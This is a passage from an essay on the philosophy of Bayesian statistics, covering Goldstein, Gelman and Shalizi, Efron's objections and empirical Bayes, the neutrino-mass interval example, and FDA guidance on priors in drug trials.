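Goldstein therefore treats today's conditional probability as a forecast of tomorrow's belief. He assumes only that if you are sure you will later prefer one small penalty to another, you should not prefer the second now. From this he proves that your later belief equals today's conditional probability plus an error you expect to average zero. So the doctors could have planned to say 0.68 after 14 recoveries in 20, and still say 0.2 when they saw that the last six patients had not recovered. This account fits the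 subjective theory better than Box's division does, but it gives no method for choosing the new number. Gelman and Shalizi also doubt that Savage meant the theory to apply outside small worlds.

Gelman and Shalizi's position also has a weakness, because if nobody believes the prior, it is not clear why anyone should act on the posterior. *Dennis Lindley's "Philosophy of Statistics"* (2012) quotes Lindley on people who treat a prior as a mere device for producing procedures, a view he rejected. Gelman and Shalizi can answer that a model that has passed severe tests deserves some trust, at least for the kind of prediction tested. That is convincing for voting patterns, where there is plenty of data to test against, but less so for a single decision about a rare disease. Gelman concedes that the philosophy is underdeveloped, according to a contribution to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's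 "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019).

### Why Efron stayed outside

In 1986 Efron asked in the title of an article why everyone was not a Bayesian. He gave four reasons:

- Fisher's methods were almost automatic.
- Frequentists paid more attention to building models.
- They could solve one part of a complicated problem separately.
- They had taken the high ground of scientific objectivity.

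Lindley replied that one of Efron's examples was full of Greek letters, "as if this unusual alphabet was a repository of truth". His objection was reasonable, because nobody can have an opinion about θ without knowing what it stands for.

Software has since removed much of the first objection, and Gelman and Shalizi answer part of the second. The fourth remains, and in 2013 Efron still called the need for a prior a "deal-breaker" for frequentists when no genuine experience supports it. As he describes it, Bayesians aim for the best performance under one prior that they presume correct, while frequentists want to do reasonably well whatever the truth is.

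The best reply is that a method with a good long-run record can still give absurd answers in particular cases. Efron himself gives an example in *Bayesians, Frequentists, and Scientists*. Physicists had estimated the mass of the neutrino, a very light particle, at about −1 on a scale where the standard error was 1. The usual 95 per cent upper limit would be 0.64. If the estimate had been −2, the limit would have been −0.36, although no mass can be negative. A Bayesian with a flat prior on the possible masses would give limits of 1.4 for the first estimate and 1.05 for the second. Frequentists can also repair the method, and the physicists mostly preferred a different kind of confidence interval.

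Efron's favourite compromise was empirical Bayes, which Turing's species formula anticipated. In a study of 6,033 genes in men with and without prostate cancer, the largest difference was 5.29 standard errors. Efron used the spread of all the results in place of a personal prior and reduced the estimate to 4.07, because the largest of many results tends to be inflated by chance. In 2015 he published a way to calculate how much a Bayesian estimate from a Markov chain would vary in repeated samples. McKinney (2015) welcomed the method in *On Efron's "Frequentist Accuracy of Bayesian Estimates"*. By then Efron regularly used Bayesian methods but still judged them by frequentist standards.

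### Priors that other people will accept

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2026 leaves room for several of these positions. It allows a threshold based on how often useless drugs pass, which Efron would recognize. Goldstein also wants published work to show the results under other reasonable priors. But a company that interprets the posterior probability directly needs a prior that the agency also finds credible, which is a step away from personal probability. Oke's preference for published research over one expert's opinion moves further from it.

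Savage gave up on finding a rule for people who hold different priors but must act together. Drug companies and regulators now have to settle such differences by discussion for each trial.
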